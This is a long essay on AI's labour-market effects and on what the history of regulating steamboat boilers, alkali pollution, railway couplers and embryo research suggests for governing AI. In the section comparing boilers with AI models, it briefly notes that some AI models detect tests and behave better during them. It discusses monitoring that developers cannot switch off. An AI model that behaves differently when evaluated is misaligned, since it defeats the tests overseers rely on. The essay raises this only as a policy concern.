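*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that taxes and subsidies could leave every group of workers better off from AI, including those it replaces. But this result assumes that nothing is lost in the transfer, because people work the same amount whatever the tax. It also assumes that the government pays the compensation. If a legislature promises compensation and cancels it after the next election, the workers receive nothing.

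In the latest version of their model, published in 2026, Korinek and Stiglitz find that as technology makes labour less valuable, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but beyond a certain point it becomes less so, and governments should rely more on redistribution. Their analysis of robots suggests why. If a robot can do a job for $10 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than $10 to do it. A $3 tax on the robot raises that ceiling to $13. When the robot costs only $1, the same tax raises the ceiling to just $4, and a tax large enough to restore the old wage would mean losing much of what the robot could produce. In an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek therefore describes steering as a way to gain time while governments build institutions for an economy that depends less on work.

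### The case for leaving inventors alone

Real officials have to choose between two prototypes, each with its own lobbyist, without the numbers in the table. The economist Joshua Gans raises this problem with Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's scheme in *WTF is pro-worker AI*. In their scheme, only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. A tool that lets a nurse do part of a doctor's job counts as mixed, because it helps nurses but exposes doctors to competition. Gans points out that universal schooling also exposed people who could already read to competition, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. An AI teaching aid might lead schools to hire more teachers, or it might let less-trained people replace them. He doesn't think anyone can tell in advance which will happen.

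Korinek and Stiglitz's work gives Gans some unintended support. In the 2021 version, they found that a planner who wants to raise wages should often favour innovations that make capital, rather than labour, more productive. This holds when the two are complements, so that better machines increase the need for people to work with them. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that a technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions that no planner in Washington can anticipate.

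The policy analyst Adam Thierer drew a general rule from this kind of uncertainty in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. In his view, courts and existing laws can deal with most problems as they appear. His favourite example is the internet. Although government money had built the early network, nobody needed a licence to open a bookshop on it or start an encyclopedia that anyone could edit. An official asked in 1985 to steer computer networks toward their best use would not have considered either.

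The best-known evidence that the public benefits from such freedom comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he estimated that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices. His estimate counts against the worry that inventors will keep all the gains from a new technology.

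Nordhaus's estimate is an average, though, and a cheaper shirt does not make up for a weaver's lost income. Even when society receives most of the gains from innovation, firms can choose the wrong inventions, because they respond to the small share they keep. Suppose one invention would be worth $1 billion to society and its maker could keep 5%, while another would be worth $3 billion but its maker could keep only 1%. A firm would earn $50 million from the first and $30 million from the second, so it would build the less valuable one.

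Gans would accept a measured market failure as a reason to act, and his example is the unpriced cost of pollution. He and the Acemoglu of *Distorted Innovation* therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Correcting a tax code that favours machines over workers requires much less foresight than choosing between two AI systems. Thierer's rule also works best when mistakes are easy to reverse, which is true of a bad online shop but not of a released pathogen.

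Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to keep most of this freedom while taking such dangers into account. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that profit does not reliably lead to the right technologies, but that giving a government or a single company control over AI would also be dangerous. He proposed "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Under this approach, developers and funders would focus on technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as faster vaccines, software that is harder to break into, tools that help people judge what they read, and indoor air filters, which protect everyone in a room without anyone having to decide who the attackers are.

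This approach is steering in the sense used here, though without a central authority. It suits air filters better than AI, because a system that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing the software and for breaking into it. Clean air also benefits people who haven't paid for it, which is the usual reason for asking a government to pay. When Buterin returned to the subject in 2025, he supported legal liability and considered a stronger fallback that would require a good deal of central control. In an emergency, international bodies would be able to temporarily cut the world's computing power by 90% or more.

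### What AI has done to jobs so far

Two studies from 2025 seem to point in opposite directions. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, tracks employment in American payroll records after the release of ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. Wages hardly changed. The job losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than assist with it, as Acemoglu and Johnson would expect.

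In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had made no measurable difference to either, and they ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Users reported saving only around 3% of their working time.

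The results are compatible, since a loss confined to people in their first jobs can easily be hidden in an average over all ages. The studies also cover different countries, and some of the American decline may reflect higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic hiring boom, although the American study controls for shocks to individual firms. The data in both studies predate the more capable systems of 2026.

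Customer support shows how hard it is to sort AI tools by their effect on workers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant let support agents resolve about 15% more problems an hour, and that beginners gained the most. An official who read that study could reasonably have subsidised the tool as good for new workers. Yet young customer service workers are among those whose employment fell in the American payroll records. The payroll data don't show that this or any other tool put them out of work, but making beginners more productive did not guarantee that firms would want more of them.

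Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs, partly because it makes mistakes. They argue that an AI adviser can be useful without being right nearly all the time, as an automatic system must be. But this argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. It is also as much a reason for firms to choose helpful designs on their own as for governments to intervene. No country has run a large programme of worker-friendly AI whose results economists could compare with the market's.

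### Backlash

Jeremy Shapiro, research director at the European Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the harm from disruption extends well beyond wages. His 2026 essay in The Ideas Letter, *The Next Great Transformation*, applies Karl Polanyi's work to AI. Polanyi argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that nineteenth-century governments tried to run society as a market, treating labour, land and money as ordinary goods, and that people then sought protection from the damage. He called this combination of expanding markets and social resistance the "double movement".

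Resistance could produce dictators as well as factory laws and pensions. In the early 1930s, Germany's democratic governments cut spending and let prices fall to protect the country's credit under the gold standard. When people could no longer bear the hardship, Polanyi wrote, authority passed to the Nazis. After the war, Western countries built welfare states that let markets keep changing while protecting people from the worst effects.

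Shapiro sees the United States repeating the older mistake by investing heavily in AI while doing little to cushion its effects. Europe spends 19.2% of its income on social protection but builds few of the leading AI systems. China deliberately adjusts the pace of adoption. He reports that it has held back self-driving cars, partly because millions of people drive for a living, while pushing automation in factories and elder care, where workers are scarce. He considers this a serious way to fit technology to society, but a brittle one because it rests on control rather than consent.

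If he is right, the two-design example leaves out a political risk. Under design A, workers are 6 units worse off until the compensation arrives, and in the meantime they may elect someone who cancels the arrangement. Money may also not be enough. Law firms and consultancies report using AI for work that junior staff used to do, and compensation doesn't replace an entry-level job that starts a career. In The Ideas Letter, Shapiro therefore proposes support that expands automatically as jobs disappear, shorter hours without loss of pay, and a right for workers to be consulted before an employer lets AI affect their hiring, pay or schedules. He would also slow the deployment of AI in sensitive fields such as health care and education.

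Polanyi's theory is hard to test because a countermovement can be progressive, fascist or merely in favour of tariffs, so almost any upheaval seems to confirm it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* points to a milder case, the American Free Silver movement of the 1890s, in which technological disruption fed a populist demand for redistribution. The hand-loom weavers are harder for the theory to explain. They had as much cause for revolt as anyone and rioted, petitioned and marched for the vote, but the British state put the protests down and survived. In 1835, sixteen years after Peterloo, a parliamentary committee was still taking evidence on how little food a weaver's wage would buy.

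## What did enforcement add when the safety device already existed?

In 1835, researchers from Philadelphia were blowing up boilers in a quarry to find out why steamboats exploded. A year later William Gossage, an alkali manufacturer in Worcestershire, invented a tower that could remove nearly all the acid from a factory's waste gas. Yet Congress did not pass an effective boiler law until 1852, and Parliament did not require alkali makers to condense their acid until 1863. American railways also had automatic couplers and air brakes for years before the law required them.

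When a safety device and a law arrive together, it is very hard to tell which one saved lives. If the device comes first, the years before the law at least show how far owners will adopt it voluntarily. Comparing those years with the years after the law is only a rough test, because traffic, materials and record-keeping were also changing.

### Boilers on the western rivers

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries ran on crude high-pressure engines. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) quotes an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. After the Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

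The institute's experiments showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen and then explode, as many people believed. They also showed that pumping water into a dangerously hot boiler lowered the pressure, though many people thought it made the pressure shoot up. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts from it in an edition of 10,000.

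Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The main engine drove the pump that fed the boiler, so the pump stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fire burning to save time at departure, and the water level fell until the fire was heating and weakening bare metal. A pump with its own power supply, known as the "doctor", solved this problem, and many owners installed one in the years before 1852.

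Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other states followed, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws covered only travel within each state and did almost nothing. In 1838, after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, Congress passed the first federal safety law. Local federal judges appointed inspectors, who had to be skilled and have no stake in making boilers, but the law gave them no criteria for passing or failing a boiler. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was the inspector's only income from the work. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the law on explosions or deaths.

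The 1852 law was much stronger. The government now paid for inspections, and nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the president, oversaw the local boards. Working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots and could order repairs at any time. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) adds that inspectors could question witnesses under oath, and that each boat needed at least two safety valves, one of them behind a locked grating. Anyone who overloaded or tampered with a valve risked 18 months in prison.

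The rate of steamboat explosions had already fallen by nearly two-thirds before the strong law took effect. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply about 23 explosions per billion person-miles (a person-mile is one person travelling one mile) on the western rivers in 1833–37, 8 in 1848–52 and 2 in 1853–60.

A statistical model fitted to the years before the law and projected forward, combined with traffic figures, implies that about 131 explosions would have occurred between 1853 and 1860 without the law. The actual number was 47. The gap was widest in 1853, with 22 expected explosions and 5 actual ones, and had shrunk to 10 and 6 by 1860. If the projection is right, the inspectors mostly brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway, but this still spared the people on about 84 boats from an explosion.

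The projection could be wrong. Besides the doctor pump, owners were adopting better water gauges and replacing cast iron with wrought iron in the ends of their boilers. If these changes happened to take full effect in 1853, their results would appear in the model as effects of the law. Langlois and colleagues checked the data for similar breaks in other years and found none in 1848 or 1850, and weaker ones in 1854 and 1856. That makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers suspect that federal research on boilers did more for safety than federal inspection, which would be evidence for the value of a different kind of state capacity.

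The records are also poor. For 1852, their series implies about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* claims more than 700 in eight months from only seven explosions, apparently nationwide. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that more than 500 people had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in seven months of 1852, and not one passenger in the same months of 1853. The writer had campaigned for the law and admitted to "some little pride" in it. But the magazine itself complained in *Steamboat Inspectors* that most boats in its district were not ready for the new rules and that the inspectors had been "too free and easy" with their owners.

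The law also failed to prevent the worst steamboat disaster. In April 1865 the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi while carrying several times its legal number of passengers, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. The death toll probably exceeded the Titanic's, according to *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852*, a post on a mariners' forum. An annual test and a licence could do little to stop a captain and army officers from choosing to overload the boat.

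### Acid from the alkali works

British alkali works turned salt into soda for soap, glass and paper. The process gave off hydrogen chloride, a gas that forms hydrochloric acid in water, and it killed trees and crops for miles around. Because the gas dissolves readily in water, Gossage's tower brought the two together before the gas reached the chimney.

By the early 1860s the principal manufacturers condensed the gas by some such method, but others did not. According to Hansard, the Home Office minister H. A. Bruce explained why to the Commons in June 1863. Condensing the gas was rather expensive, and makers could profitably dispose of only about a third of the acid. Victims could sue, but works now stood close together and had taller chimneys, so nobody could prove whose gas had killed a particular field. Some manufacturers had earlier proposed an association whose own inspectors would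 visit members' works daily, a stricter regime than the one Parliament later chose, but they could not get every firm to cooperate and the plan failed.

The makers therefore had some reason to want a law, and they helped to write it. Hawes (1995), in *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890*, notes that they agreed to its main requirement, which was for every works to condense at least 95% of its acid gas. A court case may also have encouraged them. In January 1863 a judge in St Helens, a Lancashire town full of chemical works, ruled that a farmer could recover all his losses from any one of the firms polluting his land. A higher court overturned this principle only after the Alkali Act had passed.

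The Act let inspectors enter a works at any hour, but not tell its owner how to condense the gas. According to the Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate*, the government appointed the chemist Robert Angus Smith and four sub-inspectors to cover the whole country. Lord Derby, a landowner who had pressed for the law, doubted that it would work. Hansard records that in April 1863 he warned that many manufacturers would sooner pay the proposed fine of £2 a day than buy new equipment. In the earlier calculation, F was too small. In July, according to Hansard, he complained in the Lords that an amendment had "almost deprived the measure of practical utility".

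Two years later, Derby was delighted to have been wrong. Practical inspection had begun in March 1864, and by the following February every works was meeting the 95% standard. He told the Lords that the escape of acid had fallen from 4,000 tons a week to 43, but the first figure was for dilute acid and the second for dry gas. In Hansard's report of the same speech, Smith puts the earlier escape of gas at 1,000 tons a week, so the fall was about 96% rather than the 99% Derby's figures imply.

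Even the 1,000 tons is an estimate, because nobody had measured the gas before the inspectors came. But Smith reported that, for some time after inspection began, some works were losing 40% of their gas and 16% was "a very common amount". If every works had been losing 16%, about 530 tons would have escaped each week, and the fall to 43 tons would still be more than 90%. It is hard to think of anything else that could have caused such a change within a year. The tower was already 28 years old, and although demand for acid grew, it would have reduced losses more slowly.

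The inspectors achieved most of this without punishing anyone. Smith wrote that manufacturers who thought themselves blameless were surprised to learn they were releasing several times the legal limit. One large owner, who had been paying his neighbours £150 a year in damages, spent £300 on alterations that brought his works within the law, and recovered the cost in two years. He could have made the alterations at any time. The inspectors also advised on how to run the plant, since few works employed a trained chemist.

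Owners could still release gas when no inspector was there. Alfred Fletcher, a sub-inspector, therefore designed a sealed device that sat in the flue and took samples for days at a time. Hawes reports that the inspectors also took some firms to court. The first two prosecutions for missing the 95% standard were against firms in St Helens.

St Helens also shows how narrow the success was. The Act's 95% applied to acid in the air, and some of the acid ended up in the water instead. Makers who could not sell their acid poured much of it into a local brook, where it mixed with the liquid draining from heaps of alkali waste and produced hydrogen sulphide, a gas whose rotten-egg smell carried up to eight miles. For two decades the manufacturers put off both the town council and Smith, pleading that the remedies were costly and uncertain and that the town depended on their works for jobs. By 1890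 only two local firms were recovering sulphur from their waste by the best available method. Pollution in the town had declined by then, but partly because a rival process was driving its alkali works out of business.

Garwood's *Green Crusaders or Captives of Industry?* examines how arbitrating between industry and its neighbours strained Smith and Fletcher's scientific neutrality. Their conciliatory manner helped when remedies were cheap, but much less when they were expensive.

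### Factory laws with and without inspectors

In 1863 the only office Derby could compare to the alkali inspectors' was that of the factory inspectors. Britain had tried factory laws both with and without inspectors. An Act of 1802 limited apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to twelve hours' work a day and required owners to keep the mills clean and aired. Local magistrates were supposed to appoint two unpaid visitors, a magistrate and a clergyman, for the mills in their district. Few visited regularly, and most owners ignored the law.

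The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and shortened the hours of older ones. It also provided for four salaried inspectors, who could enter a mill, question the people in it and bring offenders to court. Four men could not watch several thousand mills, and at first they could not verify a child's age, because England had no civil register of births until 1837. But they reported regularly to the government, so ministers at least learned where the law was failing.

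This contrast is weaker evidence than the alkali figures. The two laws covered different children, and mills were already replacing pauper apprentices with children who lived at home. Mills also had no safety device to install. An owner who obeyed gave up hours of cheap labour every week, whereas an alkali maker could build a tower once and perhaps profit from it.

### Couplers and brakes

To join two American freight cars in the 1880s, a trainman stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into place and dropped in a pin. To slow the train, men climbed along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869, and by 1880 railways had fitted his automatic version to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. These were mainly for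 passenger trains. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* dates a brake suitable for long freight trains to about 1887. Railways began installing it the next year, along with automatic couplers, because both raised productivity as well as safety.

A coupler is little use unless the next car has one that fits, and American freight trains mixed cars from many companies. A railway that converted its cars early would pay the full cost and get only part of the benefit. Accidents also cost employers little. Around 1900, only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received any compensation, and the average payment was roughly half a year's wages.

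The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 gave railways until 1 January 1898 to fit automatic couplers and enough power brakes for the engineer to control the train. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, then allowed extensions, and *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) dates full compliance to August 1900. Each violation carried a $100 fine. The Act also made it easier for workers to sue, since a railway could no longer argue that a worker who kept working with illegal equipment had accepted the risk. Railways that complied could refuse badly equipped cars from other lines, so a railway that delayed risked losing business as well as paying fines.

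Federal inspection came late, with the Interstate Commerce Commission's *Rules for inspection of safety appliances* (1903) dating from April 1901, after the final extension had run out. The U.S. Congress later divided the country into fifty districts for locomotive boiler inspection, with an inspector in each.

McDonald gives yearly casualties from coupling and uncoupling, together with the number of trainmen. They yield these rates:

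| Year | Trainmen | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Injuries fell by 40% before the original deadline and by more than 60% in the five years after 1897. The later fall fits the law's timetable well, but the earlier one is harder to interpret because some railways were probably preparing for the deadline and some would have converted anyway. A depression after 1893 may also have contributed, since accidents usually decline in a slump, when traffic is lighter and crews contain fewer new men. But railways reported accidents more fully in later years, so the real improvement may have been larger than the table shows.

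Britain is a useful comparison because its railways did not adopt automatic couplers. By Aldrich's figures, coupling deaths among British trainmen fell from 0.94 per thousand in 1889 to 0.74 in 1901, while the American rate fell from 1.73 to 0.78. If the British decline of 0.20 stands for general improvement, the new couplers might account for the remaining 0.75 of the American decline of 0.95. The law's effect was only the part of that 0.75 due to couplers that railways would not have installed by 1901 on their own.

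The British figures are also evidence against treating a compulsory device as the only answer. In 1901, Britain's old couplings were slightly safer than America's automatic ones. The International Labour Office's *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers* reports that British inspecting officers opposed a change because they thought the companies' own rules gave enough protection. A later official committee asked whether so few accidents could justify the expense and disruption. In America, the death rate of trainmen from all causes rose from 6.45 per thousand in 1895 to 7.35 in 1901. Couplers did not prevent collisions, and much of the rest of the job was as dangerous as before.

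### Private inspectors

The best case for leaving inspection to private firms comes from the boilers the steamboat laws did not cover. In 1866, the year after the Sultana disaster, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It adapted an idea from Manchester, where steam users had set up an inspection association in the 1850s. The company sent its own engineers to examine factory boilers and insured the ones they approved. Since it had to pay if an insured boiler exploded, it had good reason to reject dangerous boilers and keep inspecting the others.

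Without any boiler law, the company trained inspectors, advised owners on design and published records of explosions in its own magazine. It strictly needed the state only for courts to enforce its contracts. Owners had a reason to buy inspection even if victims could not sue, because an owner whose boiler exploded lost the boiler, probably part of the factory and several weeks' production. This made private inspection much easier to sell to boiler owners than to alkali makers, whose gas mostly ruined other people's land.

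But the company could not inspect boilers whose owners didn't want a policy. Thousands of American boilers exploded between 1870 and 1910. Comparing insured boilers with the rest would overstate the value of inspection, because careful owners were more likely to buy insurance. Boilers were also changing, as steel replaced wrought iron.

In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote detailed legal rules for boilers. Manufacturers feared that each state would write different rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a common code, completed in 1914. The code had no legal force at first, but states and cities gradually wrote it into law. Many also let insurance companies' inspectors carry out the required inspections once the inspectors had proved their competence to the state. Private bodies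 supplied most of the expertise and many of the inspectors, and governments made the rules binding on owners who would not have followed them voluntarily.

Insurance also works badly when premiums don't reflect risk. Between 1911 and 1921 most American states made employers compensate injured workers automatically, and large firms responded by guarding machines and setting up safety departments. Small firms improved less because, as Aldrich explains, they paid about the same premium however many accidents they had, so a safer workshop saved them almost nothing.

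### From boilers to AI models

The annual boiler test was simple. An inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would usually leak or crack without exploding. The test could miss faults, such as corrosion that set in a month later, but a boiler that passed had held more pressure than it would need to in service. Alkali inspectors could likewise measure the acid in a flue, and anyone could see whether a freight car had an automatic coupler.

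AI has no equivalent of working pressure. A test can show that a model is dangerous, if the model helps to design a weapon or breaks into a computer. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because users will make requests that no tester thought of, and no one knows how large a safety margin to apply. Unlike a boiler, some AI models can also detect a test and behave better during it, as the people who ran the alkali works sometimes did when an inspector came. Fletcher's answer was a sealed sampler in the flue. The AI counterpart is monitoring that runs while a model is in use and that its developer cannot switch off, though it would have to detect harm that is much harder to recognise than acid.

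The failures of the 1838 steamboat law are relevant to the auditors that AI companies agreed to hire in 2026. The law's inspectors had no criteria for passing a boiler and took their fees from the owners they inspected. Hartford was also paid by the firms it inspected, which shows that this arrangement can work, but Hartford lost money when it passed a bad boiler. An AI auditor who is paid either way, and who works to standards the industry is still writing, is closer to the 1838 inspector. Clear standards and liability for careless work would help.

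Some of the remedies that worked in these cases would carry over to AI fairly easily. A law can require a result and let the company choose the method, as the 95% rule did. Inspectors can check whether a developer has secured its model weights, run the tests it promised and reported its accidents, without judging whether the model is safe. A government can also pay for research that companies would not publish, as the Treasury did when it hired the Franklin Institute. Such research may matter more than inspection while people still disagree about why a technology fails, as steamboat engineers did in the 1830s.

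The timetable of steamboat regulation is a poor guide for AI. Steamboat engines had a standard design by the end of the 1830s, so the inspectors of 1852 were examining a familiar machine, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Congress also passed its boiler laws after repeated disasters, which is an intolerable way to learn about an accident that could kill millions. Drug and nuclear regulators have instead made companies prove safety before selling a drug or operating a reactor, though this is difficult when nobody knows what would count as proof.

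Bruce explained in 1863 why the government's bill covered alkali works and left out other trades that did as much harm. He told the Commons that in alkali works "an undoubted remedy had been discovered", whereas nobody could be so certain about the others. By that standard, a legislature could now require AI companies to protect model weights from theft and to filter questions about dangerous pathogens, but not yet to build an aligned model, because no inspector would know how to recognise one.

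## How have democracies decided what a new technology is for?

Everyone wanted to prevent boiler explosions on the Mississippi, and by 1863 even the alkali makers accepted that they should condense their acid. People argued about cost and method, but rarely about the aim. Research on human embryos was a harder case because some people saw it as medicine and others as killing. Britain nevertheless adopted a rule that has lasted since 1990, and people who write about AI often cite it as a model.

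### The Warnock committee

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory. Cavaliere (2017) writes in *A 14-day limit for bioethics* that the initial excitement soon gave way to a more critical mood. IVF also left spare embryos, and someone had to decide whether scientists could experiment on them. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock.

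The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock Report, lists the committee's sixteen members. They included six doctors, three people from the law, two social workers and a professor of theology. Only one, the biologist Anne McLaren, studied embryos for a living. The committee heard from about 300 individuals and organisations and received 695 letters and submissions from the public, but regretted that few minority groups had replied. It never published the evidence, so nobody can check how much the letters influenced it.

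The members disagreed about as much as the letter writers did, and they admitted that no one can prove a matter of ultimate value. Adding up benefits and harms would not settle the question either, because some people objected to the research itself, whatever it might cure. But the letter writers generally wanted some limits, so the committee looked for a law that people could accept even if they would have preferred a different one. It treated the law as a minimum and left anyone with stricter views free to live by them.

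This reasoning works well for a couple who disapprove of IVF, since they can decline it. It is much less satisfactory for someone who believes an embryo is a person, because refusing to do embryo research yourself doesn't protect anyone else's embryos.

The committee also declined to say when a person's life begins. *The beginning of becoming a human* explains that it regarded that question as a mixture of fact and moral judgement, and instead asked up to what stage people could justify destroying an embryo. Members considered the fifth day after fertilisation, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb, and the eleventh, when it finishes implanting. McLaren suggested the fourteenth. The primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will be, appears at about that time. An embryo can split into twins only before the streak appears, so until then the number of individuals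 is not settled.

The 14-day limit was also practical. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's remark that "everyone can count up to 14" and keep records. An inspector could enforce the limit by checking a laboratory's logbook. An American government report had already proposed the same limit in 1979, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*.

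People on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary. Some supporters of research thought scientists should continue for as long as they could keep an embryo alive, while opponents wanted a ban. Cavaliere replies that the committee's job was to find a rule the public would trust, not to produce the most consistent moral theory. That is a good answer to anyone who asks why the limit is 14 days and not 13, since speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but a weaker one to the three committee members who refused to endorse any embryo research.

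### From a near-ban to a licence

When Parliament debated the report in the autumn of 1984, most speakers in both houses opposed embryo research. That December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos for anything except helping an infertile woman become pregnant. In February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011, *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*).

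The bill failed because its opponents used up the time left to debate it. On its last available day, in June, the Labour MP Dennis Skinner did this with a debate about when to hold a by-election. A minority thus used the rules of the house to stop a bill that had won a vote by more than three to one. Accounts of the 14-day rule often present it as a triumph of calm deliberation, and they should include this episode.

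Medical bodies used the delay to set up a voluntary licensing authority. According to *Species Choice and Model Use*, applicants had to explain why animals would not do and name a clinical problem that the work might help solve. Researchers also lobbied MPs, and their best argument was preimplantation genetic diagnosis, the testing of an IVF embryo for inherited disease before it is transferred to the womb. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when interviewers asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases.

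Powell approved of such testing, which split his own side, and he challenged scientists to show that they were working on it. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that this pressure is a large part of why scientists started. A team had tested rabbit embryos in 1968, but nobody made a serious effort with human ones until 1986. A new method for copying tiny amounts of DNA became available at about the same time, so political pressure doesn't fully explain the timing. But researchers had tested animal embryos without that method and had shown little interest in testing human ones. If Theodosiou and Johnson are right, the argument in Parliament affected which medical technology scientists developed, as well as whether they were allowed to develop it.

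In 1987 the British government published two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and one permitting it, and left the choice to a free vote. Five days before the Commons voted in April 1990, a London team led by Robert Winston announced the first pregnancy after embryo testing. MPs voted 364 to 193 to permit research.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses clinics and research projects. Most of its members are neither doctors nor embryo researchers. According to *The embryo as moral work object*, the authority was crucial to passing the Act because it made scientists publicly accountable. Many MPs would probably not have trusted a limit that researchers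 enforced themselves.

A fair procedure does not determine what a democracy will decide, and some procedures never produce a decision. Other democracies had the same biological knowledge but decided differently. Germany banned destructive embryo research in the same year. In the United States, the 1979 proposal was never adopted. Congress has denied federal money to research that destroys embryos since 1996, but no federal law stops private laboratories from doing it.

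### A limit that scientists can now reach

For the rule's first 26 years, scientists could keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for only about seven days, so the compromise did not restrict their research. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and calls to extend the limit followed immediately.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day guideline. In 2024 the HFEA recommended 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, proposed 30 days in *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule* (2026). Each project would also have its own time limit, which the researchers would have to justify and the HFEA would enforce. The Council explained that 30 days would give scientists more scope to study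 the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Its working group also considered 56 days, which had less public support, according to 许's *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news story.

The council had consulted the public carefully. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes discussions with 129 people from 21 community groups, followed by a Citizens' Summit of around 100 people who roughly reflected the British population. The summit met six times in February and March 2026 and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law and faith. Most participants wanted to keep a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it. They agreed that research must never reach the stage at which an embryo could feel pain.

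Experts chose the number of days, though the public helped shape the conditions attached to it. Nobody asked participants to vote on whether the limit should be 14 or 30 days. The head of the working group said that the public supported extending the rule to improve health, but Sciencewise reports only that participants held different views on a change.

Opponents responded quickly. LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026), a campaigning article from Right to Life UK, calls the plan "extreme and inhumane". 许 also reports a more measured objection from the bioethicist Ben Hurlbut. He accepts that longer experiments would probably teach scientists a great deal, but points out that society forbids some experiments on people even when the knowledge would be valuable and the subject consents.

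Parliament has not yet decided. It is entitled to change the limit, and a limit still counts as one if MPs reconsider it in public after 36 years. But people who accepted the 1990 bargain because it fixed a boundary have some reason to feel cheated if Parliament moves the boundary as soon as scientists reach it. AI companies' pledges to pause raise the same problem, since several companies weakened theirs when keeping them was about to become expensive.

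### Asilomar and Cambridge

American biologists tried writing the rules themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Some worried about putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. About 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments.

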